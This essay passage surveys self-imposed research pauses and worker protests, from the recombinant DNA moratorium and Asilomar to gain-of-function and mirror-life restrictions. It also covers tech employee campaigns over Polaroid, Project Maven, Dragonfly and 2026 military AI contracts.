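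Plans changed more than budgets did. By 1989, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Scaled-Down Look of Star Wars* reported that the programme had shifted from directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, to kinetic-energy interceptors, which smash into their targets. The study probably helped to postpone lasers to the distant future, but the administration had started promoting interceptors in early 1987, before the study appeared, because it could deploy them sooner. Scientists inside the programme then damaged the interceptor plan too, when an August 1987 report from Livermore concluded that the interceptors would not provide an effective shield. Kaplan (1987), in *Space guns will not shield US from missiles, defense lab says*, thought the report's political impact could be devastating.

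Reagan's successor continued a smaller version of the programme. In 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed and the United States had spent more than $30 billion on it, the secretary of defence announced the "end of the Star Wars era" and made defence against shorter-range missiles the first priority (GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1993)).

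## Recombinant DNA and later pauses in biology

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide. The bacterium they used, *Escherichia coli* (*E. coli*), also lives in the human gut and can exchange genes with species that cause disease. Some biologists feared that bacteria carrying a toxin gene, a new resistance to antibiotics or part of a tumour virus could infect a laboratory worker and then spread. Several of those who raised this alarm were doing the experiments themselves, whereas most of the academics who refused missile-defence money in the 1980s had little missile-defence work to give up.

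Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was the first to hold back. He had been joining DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to other DNA. Robert Pollack, a colleague at the Cold Spring Harbor laboratory, worried that the hybrid could get into *E. coli* cultures. Berg put off further experiments because he could not be certain that his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Pollack had given up nothing to raise the concern, but Berg respected his judgment and had the power to stop the experiments.

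### Two letters in thirteen months

In June 1973 biologists at a small annual meeting, the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, heard that researchers could now join DNA from almost any two sources. A majority voted to send the National Academy of Sciences a letter expressing concern, and a narrower majority voted to publish it as well. Singer and Soll (1973), who chaired the meeting, wrote that some hybrid molecules might endanger laboratory workers and the public, and they asked for a study committee. One scientist complained to Maxine Singer that the letter made the work sound hazardous when nobody could tell whether it was.

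The Academy's president asked Berg for advice, and in April 1974 Berg gathered a group at MIT. The resulting letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, usually called the Berg letter, appeared in *Science* that July with eleven signatures. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to join them in deferring two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria toxin genes or antibiotic resistance they did not already have. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to plasmids or other DNA that can copy itself. Scientists could still put ordinary animal genes into bacteria, though the signatories advised them not to do so lightly.

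The letter also asked the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines. It called for an international meeting early in 1975. It admitted that the danger was potential rather than demonstrated, and that some worthwhile experiments would have to wait or might never happen.

The 1973 letter did not ask anyone to stop work, and the Academy took about nine months to assemble a group. NIH created the committee within eleven weeks of the 1974 letter. The signers' willingness to halt their own work may have hastened the response, but the second letter also had the Academy's endorsement, made specific requests, and got wide press coverage. A worldwide halt was certainly more newsworthy than a request for a committee.

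### What the signers gave up, and why others complied

The halt affected the signers unequally. Berg's SV40 experiments fell within the second type, and some of Stanley Cohen's work on resistance plasmids at Stanford fell within the first. David Hogness, also at Stanford, was putting fruit-fly DNA into bacteria and only had to think carefully before continuing. None of them lost a salary or a post. Cohen and his collaborator Herbert Boyer also kept their commercial rights. Stanford applied for a patent on their method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the licences eventually earned the two men's universities more than $200 million.

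The signers mainly risked being beaten to a discovery, and the size of that risk depended on whether other laboratories also paused. Suppose five laboratories are equally likely to be first with an important experiment. If all five stop for seven months, each still has a one-in-five chance, but if one carries on, the other four may lose almost any chance of being first. In July 1974 the signers could not know whether everyone would stop, so the risk was real. In the end the moratorium was "universally observed", in the National Library of Medicine's words, even though many scientists protested.

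Several things helped scientists keep to the moratorium. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and the signers included many of the field's leaders, who would hear about any breach. Cohen also controlled the supply of the most useful plasmid, and he asked laboratories that wanted it to promise in writing not to use it in the riskiest experiments. Britain's Medical Research Council told its own scientists to stop. Time's *DOOMSDAY* compared the moratorium with the physicists' attempt in 1939 to withhold papers on fission. Joliot had refused to join that attempt, partly because so few eminent physicists had asked him to.

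The biologists also expected an international meeting within months, and putting off an experiment until then was much easier than giving it up. Scientists who thought the fears exaggerated could therefore comply without changing their minds, so compliance was poor evidence that a scientist was worried.

### From Asilomar to the guidelines

The meeting took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. About 150 people came, including 52 from abroad, 16 journalists and four lawyers. The participants wanted to get back to work. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* said that the new methods promised to "revolutionize the practice of molecular biology", though nobody had yet found a practical use for them. The lawyers warned that scientists could be sued if their experiments injured someone, which gave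 even the sceptics a selfish reason to want rules.

The participants agreed, though not unanimously, to replace the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments they estimated to be more dangerous. They thought a few were too dangerous to do at all. The full halt had lasted seven months.

NIH told researchers to follow the Asilomar recommendations while its committee wrote detailed guidelines, which came out in the summer of 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment. P1 meant ordinary good practice, P2 added a few precautions such as avoiding sprays, P3 required a laboratory under negative air pressure so that air flowed in, not out, and P4 required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving. The guidelines also set three levels of biological containment, which relied on the weakness of the bacteria. EK1 was a standard laboratory strain that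 seldom colonises the gut. EK2 was a strain altered so that on average only one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 was an EK2 strain whose survival rate had been confirmed by feeding tests on animals.

Each kind of containment was a backup for the other. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so if an EK2 strain spilled, about ten bacteria from each millilitre might survive. Weakened strains took longer to create than many people had hoped, and NIH did not approve the first EK2 strain until December 1976. Experiments that needed one were delayed by more than two years, much longer than the signers had agreed to in 1974.

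The guidelines were not law, but NIH funded the great majority of recombinant DNA research in the United States and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Universities had to set up committees to review their scientists' plans. To keep their grants, biologists now had to follow the guidelines, whether they had observed the moratorium out of respect for Berg or thought the whole effort absurd.

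Enforcement was mild at first. Early in 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a plasmid NIH had not yet certified. They destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved plasmid, and some of them later had to explain themselves to a Senate subcommittee. In 1980, Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant genes into two patients abroad without his university's permission, and NIH took away some of his funding.

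Following the guidelines remains "a term and condition of award" for NIH funding, according to NIH (2026), although the agency now plans to replace them. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) sets out a draft policy that would cover all laboratory biomedical research with biohazards, including unmodified disease-causing microbes. A university that accepted any NIH money would have to apply the policy to all such research on its premises, whoever paid for it. NIH took comments until 19 October 2026, and the policy would take effect six months after the final version. It would not bind companies that take no NIH money, and the agency asked how to encourage such institutions to comply voluntarily.

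### Did the scientists keep control?

Critics in the 1970s argued that the scientists had called a halt largely on their own terms. Berg's group had treated the matter as one of laboratory safety, which left out questions that other people might have asked, such as those about biological weapons, changing human genes, and whether the research should go ahead at all. The organisers also chose who came to Asilomar. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium. The membership of the NIH committee gave the critics another argument. Its first members were all scientists or doctors, and Hogness chaired the subcommittee that wrote the first draft of the guidelines, although the rules would govern his own experiments.

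The scientists' defenders replied that nobody else could have judged the hazards so early, and that Berg's group had invited reporters to its meeting. Most people who wrote in about the 1975 draft guidelines thought they were too lax, so a second subcommittee under a different chair revised them, and the full committee then chose among three versions line by line. The National Library of Medicine concludes that the guidelines avoided problems while leaving researchers as free as possible. The library is part of NIH, so it is not a neutral judge of NIH policy, but the lack of any known epidemic from recombinant bacteria supports its conclusion.

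Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a useful test because people outside the profession took control there. In 1976 Harvard planned to build a P3 laboratory. Two Harvard biologists, Ruth Hubbard and the Nobel laureate George Wald, opposed it, and the city council held a crowded hearing on 23 June, the day NIH released its guidelines. Wald and Hubbard had tenure and risked little beyond their colleagues' goodwill. In July the council asked for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work, which it later extended, and appointed a review board of residents, most of them not scientists.

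The board spent several months questioning experts on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards, such as monitoring the health of laboratory workers. The council made this an ordinance in February. The ordinance also covered private companies, which the NIH guidelines did not, and the city still licenses recombinant DNA research. New York and Maryland passed their own laws in 1978. These laws and the Cambridge ordinance contradict the National Library of Medicine's statement that none of the legal controls proposed in the 1970s became law.

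The Cambridge case offers evidence for both sides. The residents reached conclusions close to those of the scientists, which suggests that Asilomar had not hidden an obviously better answer. But the residents also used a binding rule to close a gap that the scientists had left open. Local politics helped bring this about. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had been feuding with Harvard for years, and a public fight over its new laboratory suited him. Without him, Wald and Hubbard's objections might have stayed inside the biology department.

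The federal bills are better evidence for the critics. In 1977 Kennedy proposed a national commission to regulate recombinant DNA research wherever it took place, and Representative Paul Rogers proposed a milder scheme under the health department. Many biologists lobbied hard against the stricter proposals. Well over a hundred scientists told Congress in a 1977 open letter from the Gordon Conference on nucleic acids, which had also sent the 1973 warning, that the dangers now looked smaller and that legislation could do more harm than good. The American Society for Microbiology helped organise the opposition. Kennedy withdrew support for his own bill that September, citing new scientific evidence, and a revised House bill died in 1978 without a floor vote.

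This cheap talk succeeded in blocking a rule. The lobbyists stood to gain from winning, since they would face less paperwork, while the 1974 signers had argued against their own convenience. The lobbyists' letter was therefore weaker evidence of safety than the 1974 Berg letter had been of concern. The lobbyists did have data, though. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and most agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become a cause of epidemics. NIH scientists later ran the kind of test that the Berg letter had asked for. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria, which proved far less infectious than the virus itself.

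NIH relaxed the guidelines in 1979 and in the following years, until most ordinary experiments needed few special precautions. Critics saw scientists loosening their own rules just as the first biotechnology companies were looking for profits. A statute might well have been harder to loosen, but by then most of the evidence suggested the experiments were safe, and a fixed rule would have required P3 laboratories for harmless work. Scientists do seem to have headed off federal legislation, as the critics say, but the public seems to have lost little safety as a result, as the defenders say. The public did lose a say over privately funded research, which remained outside federal biosafety rules unless some other law applied.

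The scientists who signed the 1974 letter were sincerely worried about a danger that turned out to be small. They had said only that they did not know how large it was, and a short delay was a way to find out more with little lost. If a government had treated their sacrifice as proof of danger and permanently banned the research, it would have made a serious mistake.

### Influenza researchers stop their own work

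In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it could pass through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Research that gives a microbe a new or stronger ability is called gain-of-function research. In December a US advisory board asked journals to leave out the details. On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days.

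The pause lasted a year. Yandell, in *Regulating Dangerous Research*, reports that the US government announced new policies on this kind of research in February 2013, a month after the pause ended. The influenza researchers gave up more time than most of Berg's group had, but they said they already worked safely and needed time to explain the benefits to the public. Their sacrifice was therefore evidence that they wanted to calm the controversy, perhaps partly to avoid harsher rules. Officials who took it as a sign of alarm would have misread it.

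The new policies are also hard to attribute to the pause. The experiments had already caused an uproar, the advisory board had intervened before the pause began, and many officials wanted rules anyway. The pause most likely gave the government time to write them without new experiments making headlines. Although the pause was voluntary, a funder again controlled how it ended, because researchers who depended on US funding could not resume until the government had set its conditions.

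### A statement, some accidents and a funding pause

Two years later the pressure came mainly from scientists who did not do these experiments. On 14 July 2014 a group that included the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, met in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and called itself the Cambridge Working Group. In a statement, the group called for a halt to creating new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had objectively weighed the risks and benefits, and cited Asilomar as a starting point for setting rules. About 300 people eventually signed the statement. Most worked in fields such as public health, epidemiology and biosecurity and would lose no grants if the experiments stopped. Several scientists who did such work formed a rival group, Scientists for Science, to defend it.

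On 17 October, three months after the Cambridge statement, the White House paused new funding for gain-of-function studies that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause lasted until December 2017, when case-by-case review replaced it. The government acted more strictly after 300 people with little to lose signed the statement than it had after active researchers paused their work for a year. This is the opposite of what would be expected if sacrifice were the main source of influence.

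But a run of accidents helped the group. In June 2014 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) revealed that dozens of its staff might have been exposed to live anthrax that they believed was dead. In early July workers found forgotten vials of smallpox from the 1950s in a storage room on the NIH campus. A few days later the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had accidentally sent out a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. The Cambridge statement began with these incidents, and the White House mentioned recent biosafety incidents when it announced the funding pause. None of the accidents involved a gain-of-function experiment, so they were not by themselves a reason to pause that research in particular. The scientists had probably helped to direct existing alarm towards gain-of-function work, which they had been criticising for years.

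The rules then changed several more times.

| Date | US action | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| March 2012 | Review of risky federally funded studies of 15 pathogens and toxins | Ferret experiments; researchers' pause |
| February 2013 | Extra review before funding some H5N1 studies | End of the researchers' pause |
| October 2014 | Pause in funding for some influenza, SARS and MERS studies | Accidents; Cambridge Working Group |
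| December 2017 | Funding resumes with case-by-case review | Three years of official study |
| May 2024 | Review extends to a wider range of studies | Covid-19 pandemic |
| May 2025 | Executive order suspends some research | Change of president |
| July 2026 | Ban on federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research | Executive order |

The Covid-19 pandemic explains the later changes better than any scientist's protest does. Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) attributes that year's rules to the pandemic and to concern about US-funded experiments on bat viruses in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began. Scientists disagreed about whether the virus had leaked from a laboratory or come from animals, but politicians did not need to settle the question to want tighter rules.

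The current policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026 and prohibits federal funding for seven kinds of change to a biological agent when they could do serious harm to society. These include making an agent spread more easily, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and reviving an extinct one. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals fall within the definition, and an independent board will review borderline cases. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose existing grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes this as the first explicit prohibition on such research.

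This goes further than the Cambridge Working Group's request for a halt pending an assessment, and not entirely in a direction its members wanted. Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford, had given the 2025 order cautious support, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. He says the new policy's implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", in a report excerpted in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. His worry has some basis, since Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that the 40 projects suspended in 2025 will stay suspended for now. About half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

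The American Society for Microbiology, which had helped stop Kennedy's bill in 1977, also objected to the 2026 policy. It warned that the ban would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. This time the government could act through its funding decisions without a vote in Congress, and it issued the policy despite the objections. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed instructions.

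### Giving up mirror life

The 2026 policy also bans federal funding for creating mirror organisms, in a footnote to the first of its seven categories. Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from one form of amino acid and their DNA from one form of sugar. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite form of each. Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that kill bacteria mostly work by binding to molecules of a particular shape, so they might not work on a mirror bacterium. Nobody has made one as of November 2026, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that scientists might be able to in ten to thirty years.

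In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a long technical report, concluding that nobody should create mirror bacteria. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) recounts that some of them had been working towards mirror life and had decided to stop. One was Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota. As recently as 2019, the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a team that wanted to design and build mirror cells.

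Scientists had issued a much cheaper warning in 1992, writing in *Science* that mirror organisms would be immune to attack from normal life and that anyone planning to make them should think the matter through first. Funders in the United States, China and Europe still went on to support work in this direction. After the 2024 warning, several American funders said they would not pay for attempts to create mirror life, and a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium. The scientists who issued the 2024 warning believe that nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

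This is the closest comparison in biology between a cheap warning and a costlier one about the same danger, and the costlier one did far better, but other things had changed in the 32 years between them. Making a mirror cell had gone from fantasy to a plausible project, and Covid-19 had made officials more attentive to biological risks. The later warning also included a detailed analysis instead of a few sentences, and had an organisation behind it to arrange meetings with funders and governments. Ornes's *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* traces part of the story to someone on the biosecurity staff of the foundation Open Philanthropy, who had suggested looking into the risk. In 2019 the foundation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity questions that included mirror life. The concern therefore came partly from people who were not giving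 anything up.

The researchers who stopped gave up an ambition and perhaps future grants, but they kept their jobs and most of their skills. They could still study mirror proteins, which may make longer-lasting drugs and which, according to the United Nations University, carry little risk because they can't reproduce. Mirror bacteria also promised few benefits, unlike nuclear weapons, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes gave countries a strategic advantage. A ban is easier to win when no industry, army or large group of patients wants the technology. It would be risky to infer from this case that a similar sacrifice would stop a technology that earns billions.

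The sacrifice may have mattered most within the profession. When a synthetic biologist abandons a project as interesting as a mirror cell, colleagues can't easily dismiss the warning as ignorance of the science or jealousy. But the sacrifice did not persuade everyone. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with normal ones and would not survive well. John Glass, who co-wrote the warning, says in the same article that none of the group could think of a countermeasure good enough to save the biosphere.

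Experiments could settle part of this disagreement without anyone making a mirror cell. Ireland reports that computer simulations suggest few existing antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria, but the evidence that they would escape the immune system is less certain. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert in London, wants laboratories to test immune responses next. If the tests showed that immune systems cope well, the researchers who gave up their work would look much like the signers of the Berg letter do now, as sincere people who were sensibly cautious about a danger that proved smaller than they feared.

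The footnote is a stronger sign of influence than the funders' statements because it carries penalties. The Covid-19 pandemic and the laboratory accidents help explain the policy as a whole, but neither involved mirror life, and hardly anyone in government had heard of it before the scientists' warning. The warning is therefore very likely why the footnote exists, though officials who were already writing a broad ban gave up almost nothing by adding it.

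Other governments have moved more slowly. The World Health Organization published its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* in February 2026, and Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on work that people might misuse. Huxiu reports that no government has banned the research by law. Scientists also disagree about where research should stop. Fady would rather nobody built a mirror ribosome, the machinery that would let a mirror cell make its own proteins, but drug developers might want one for manufacturing outside cells.

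Like the 1976 guidelines, the American ban applies only to people who want federal money. Stopping privately funded research would take new legislation, according to the policy. Few companies were doing recombinant DNA research in 1976, but a private mirror-life project in twenty years might have no academic partner. Glass told Noema, in *The Doomsday Organism*, that he could imagine a drug company promising to build mirror life safely and asking the public to trust it. The July policy would not prohibit this if the company took no federal money. A research funder also couldn't restrict the AI companies whose employees asked for a slowdown in July 2026.

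## Refusals, petitions and firings at technology companies

Employees can press a company to accept limits that no research funder could impose. At technology companies, they have tried petitions, boycotts, sit-ins and resignations, mostly over sales to armies, police forces and border agencies. They have leverage if their managers can't easily replace them.

### Polaroid and the South African passbooks

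In 1970 two black employees of Polaroid, the chemist Caroline Hunter and the photographer Ken Williams, discovered that South Africa's government was using the company's products to make passbooks, identity documents that black South Africans had to carry at all times or face prison. Science for the People's *Polaroid Fires Workers* describes a Polaroid system that could photograph someone and issue an identity card in 30 seconds. By the company's own figures, quoted in The Harvard Crimson's *100 Demonstrate Against Polaroid*, its equipment took 20 percent of that year's passbook photographs.

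On 8 October Hunter, Williams and their supporters demanded that Polaroid leave South Africa, state its position on apartheid publicly, and give its South African profits to liberation movements. More than 200 people, most of them workers, attended a rally (Unger, 1970, *Workers Protest Polaroid's Policy*). Polaroid refused to meet the group, and on 27 October the group called for a worldwide boycott. Employees who call for a boycott of their employer can expect to lose their jobs, and Polaroid fired Hunter for doing so. According to Collective Action in Tech, an archive of workers' protests, the company also watched and threatened the workers.

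Polaroid soon stopped selling directly to the South African government. In January 1971 it announced an "experiment". It would stay in the country but press its distributor, Frank and Hirsch, to pay black employees better, and it would give money for black education. This was a stated commitment, and much less than the workers had asked for.

Polaroid cut all its business ties with South Africa on 21 November 1977. *Polaroid presence in South Africa*, a radio programme with Hunter among its guests, calls Polaroid the first major American firm to leave for political reasons. The immediate cause was a Boston Globe article by Robert Lenzner, which reported that Polaroid's distributor had kept supplying the government in breach of their agreement. Staying had also become harder to defend because South African police had killed hundreds of people since the Soweto uprising of 1976, and the United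 Nations had imposed an arms embargo less than three weeks before Polaroid left.

Hunter had lost her job years before the withdrawal, so her sacrifice can hardly have persuaded managers in 1977. But without the workers' campaign there would probably have been no agreement for the distributor to break, and so no scandal for Lenzner to report. The campaign also had effects beyond Polaroid. *The World Is Watching* (2015) argues that the experiment led other American companies to question their presence in South Africa, and that it inspired student divestment campaigns and the Sullivan Principles, a 1977 code for American employers there.

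### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse video from drones. Google joined it in 2017 without telling most of its staff, and news of the contract leaked in March 2018. In April more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel it and to promise that Google would never build technology for war. About 4,000 employees eventually signed, and about a dozen had resigned by mid-May.

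On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, which ran until 2019. A week later it published a set of AI principles that ruled out weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. In October it withdrew from the competition for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications.

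The signers risked little. About one in twenty of Google's roughly 85,000 employees had signed, and staff were used to arguing with executives on internal mailing lists. Those who resigned gave up good salaries, but engineers who had worked at Google could find other jobs quickly. The contract was also small. It was worth about $15 million at first, according to leaked emails, although Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year. The harm from bad publicity was therefore large compared with what Google was earning, and the executive in charge of the cloud business reportedly told staff that the backlash had been terrible for the company.

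Nine Google cloud engineers refused to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates one customer's computers from everyone else's. Google needed the feature to win more sensitive military work, but managers postponed it. The engineers had direct leverage because Google could not sell the feature without their work.

The employees changed Google's policy but not the government's. The Pentagon continued Maven without Google, and Palantir, a data-analysis company with many military customers, took over much of the work. By 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract was about $1.3 billion.

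Google's prohibitions on weapons and surveillance were only ever a stated commitment, and they lasted less than seven years. The company removed them from its principles on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, co-wrote the announcement. Turner points out in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis later said "nothing's changed about our principles".

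Google had also made a second revolt harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told the reporter Beatrice Nolan that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network afterwards (*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, 2026).

### A search engine for China

In August 2018 a leak revealed Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine that Google was developing for China. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness about such projects. Jack Poulson, a research scientist at Google, resigned after spending about a month, according to AIWI, trying to get an explanation from inside the company. He described his concerns to US senators and the press. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had ended the project.

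Poulson gave up a senior research job and a good deal of money by resigning from Google. One mathematician's departure could not have stopped a large engineering project, so his influence owed little to leverage. It came more from helping senators, who could not see inside Google and needed a former employee to tell them what to ask. Resigning may have made him more credible to them, but his inside knowledge would have been valuable anyway.

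Google was also under strong pressure from other sources to end Dragonfly. Vice President Mike Pence had publicly called for it to do so, and members of both parties objected to the project. Google's privacy staff, who had learned about important parts of Dragonfly from the press, complained about its use of search data from a Chinese website, and Google reportedly cut off the developers' access to the data. If so, a quiet internal objection did much of the practical damage to the project. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) quotes two anonymous employees who called opposing one project after another "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

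### Letters that left contracts in place

Employees at other companies wrote much the same kind of letter at about the same time.

| Date | Company | Request | Signers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Microsoft | End a cloud contract with the US immigration enforcement agency | Over 100 at first | Contract kept |
| June 2018 | Amazon | Stop selling facial recognition to police and stop hosting Palantir | About 450 | Both kept; police sales paused in 2020 |
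| June 2018 | Salesforce | End work for the US border agency | About 650 | Contract kept |
| February 2019 | Microsoft | Cancel a $479 million contract for Army headsets | Over 50 at first | Contract kept |

These signers took about the same risk as the Maven signers, or slightly more because there were fewer of them. If personal risk determined how well a letter worked, their letters should have worked at least as well. The number of signers is a better explanation. Microsoft had about 131,000 employees in 2018, so 100 signatures represented less than 0.1% of its staff. Microsoft and Amazon also sold far more to governments than Google did, and had more to lose by appearing unreliable. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company would not withhold technology from the elected governments that protect people's freedom.

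Nothing suggests that the employees' letter caused Amazon to pause sales of facial recognition to police, though it could easily get the credit. Amazon stopped the sales in June 2020, two years after the employees asked it to, during mass protests over the murder of George Floyd. IBM had left the business two days earlier, and researchers had by then published evidence that such software made more mistakes on darker-skinned women.

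### Dismissals and what followed them

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led an AI ethics team at Google, threatened to leave in a dispute over a paper. She and several colleagues had written it about the risks of large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. AIWI says that her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked its publication. Google told her to withdraw it or remove the Google authors' names. She replied with conditions, including an account of who had objected, and said that if Google refused she would work out a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately and called it a resignation, but she says it fired her.

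Gebru's threat was credible, but Google preferred losing her to meeting her terms. Her dismissal drew far more attention than the paper would have. About 7,000 people signed a letter in her support, members of Congress sent the company questions, and the paper came out the following March. AIWI says the case helped bring about Google's responsible AI unit. But Google chose the unit's head itself, and the day after announcing the unit it fired Margaret Mitchell, who had led the ethics team with Gebru. The reorganisation gave researchers no right to publish findings that embarrassed the company.

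The employees who opposed Project Nimbus faced harsher consequences and achieved less. Nimbus is a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon sell cloud computing to the Israeli government. Workers at both companies published an anonymous letter against it. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (Reis, 2025) cites the letter as evidence that AI workers will act on political concerns. Later, on 16 April 2024, protesters occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California, and police arrested nine of them. Google fired 28 people the next day and about 50 within a week, by the organisers' count, including some who said they had not taken part.

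A month earlier Google had fired an engineer who shouted down one of its executives at a conference, so the people in the sit-in could expect to lose their jobs. By the standard of signalling theory this was a strong signal, and managers could hardly have doubted the protesters' sincerity. Google kept the Nimbus contract, which it said was not for highly sensitive or classified military work. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) says that Nimbus supplies AI tools to Israel's military and leading weapons manufacturers.

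A similar campaign at Microsoft got a partial result. Microsoft fired several employees in 2025 for protesting against its sales to Israel, including some who had occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. That August, the Guardian and two partner publications reported that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. In September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's services because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and Smith thanked the Guardian for its reporting. The protests kept attention on the issue and may have made Microsoft quicker to investigate. But the company acted on evidence it could check against its own records, and it kept its other Israeli military contracts.

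### Scarce skills and a shared identity

Before most of these defeats, Belfield gave two main reasons why AI workers were winning. AI researchers shared a culture, because they attended the same few conferences and had come to similar views about their responsibilities. They also had strong bargaining power, because companies needed more of them than existed. Hassabis said in 2019 that "there aren't enough researchers to go around", and specialists with little experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year.

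Belfield then assessed five conditions that labour economists think help workers in a dispute. Four favoured AI workers: their employers' products needed constant maintenance and depended on the public's goodwill, replacements were hard to find, demand for their skills exceeded supply, and many seemed willing to act together. The fifth, the structure of bargaining, favoured managers, because few technology workers belonged to unions and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

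His evidence that workers were willing to leave included a small British survey in which 16 percent of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5 percent of technology workers in general. This suggests that AI workers found leaving easier or cared more, but we can't tell which from the survey.

One of his examples shows that people other than employees can have leverage. In April 2018 fifty researchers promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with an arms company. KAIST soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without human control. Few of the fifty can have given up much, since most probably had no joint project with KAIST to cancel. But a university that wants an international reputation needs foreign colleagues. KAIST may also never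 have planned to build such weapons, in which case its promise was easy to make.

Belfield expected more people to train in AI, which would weaken workers' bargaining position unless demand for their skills grew as fast. He also thought newcomers might not share the older researchers' culture. By 2025 Reis was citing signs that technology companies were doing more military work with less resistance from their staff.

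Most engineers never had the power of a sought-after AI researcher. In a 2023 study, David Gray Widder and colleagues collected ethical concerns from 115 survey respondents and 21 interviewees who worked in software. The concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether an entire industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve these concerns, because they feared for their jobs or the organisation had reasons to ignore the problem. Signing a petition can be a serious risk for an engineer whose visa depends on an employer, even if it is no risk for a colleague.

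### The military AI letters of 2026

A large test of Belfield's explanation came in February 2026, when the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept "all lawful use" of their models. It demanded that Anthropic drop its contract's limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The government labelled it a "supply chain risk" and ordered the armed forces and defence contractors to stop using its products, and Anthropic went to court.

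Employees of rival companies backed Anthropic. Staff at Google and OpenAI asked their leaders to refuse the same demands in an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines* reported 175 signers from Google and nearly 50 from OpenAI in the first days, and the total later approached 1,000. Workers at Amazon and Microsoft signed similar letters, according to HRD's *Tech sector rallies against Pentagon demands for AI weapons use*. The shared identity Belfield described had evidently survived, at least among the signers.

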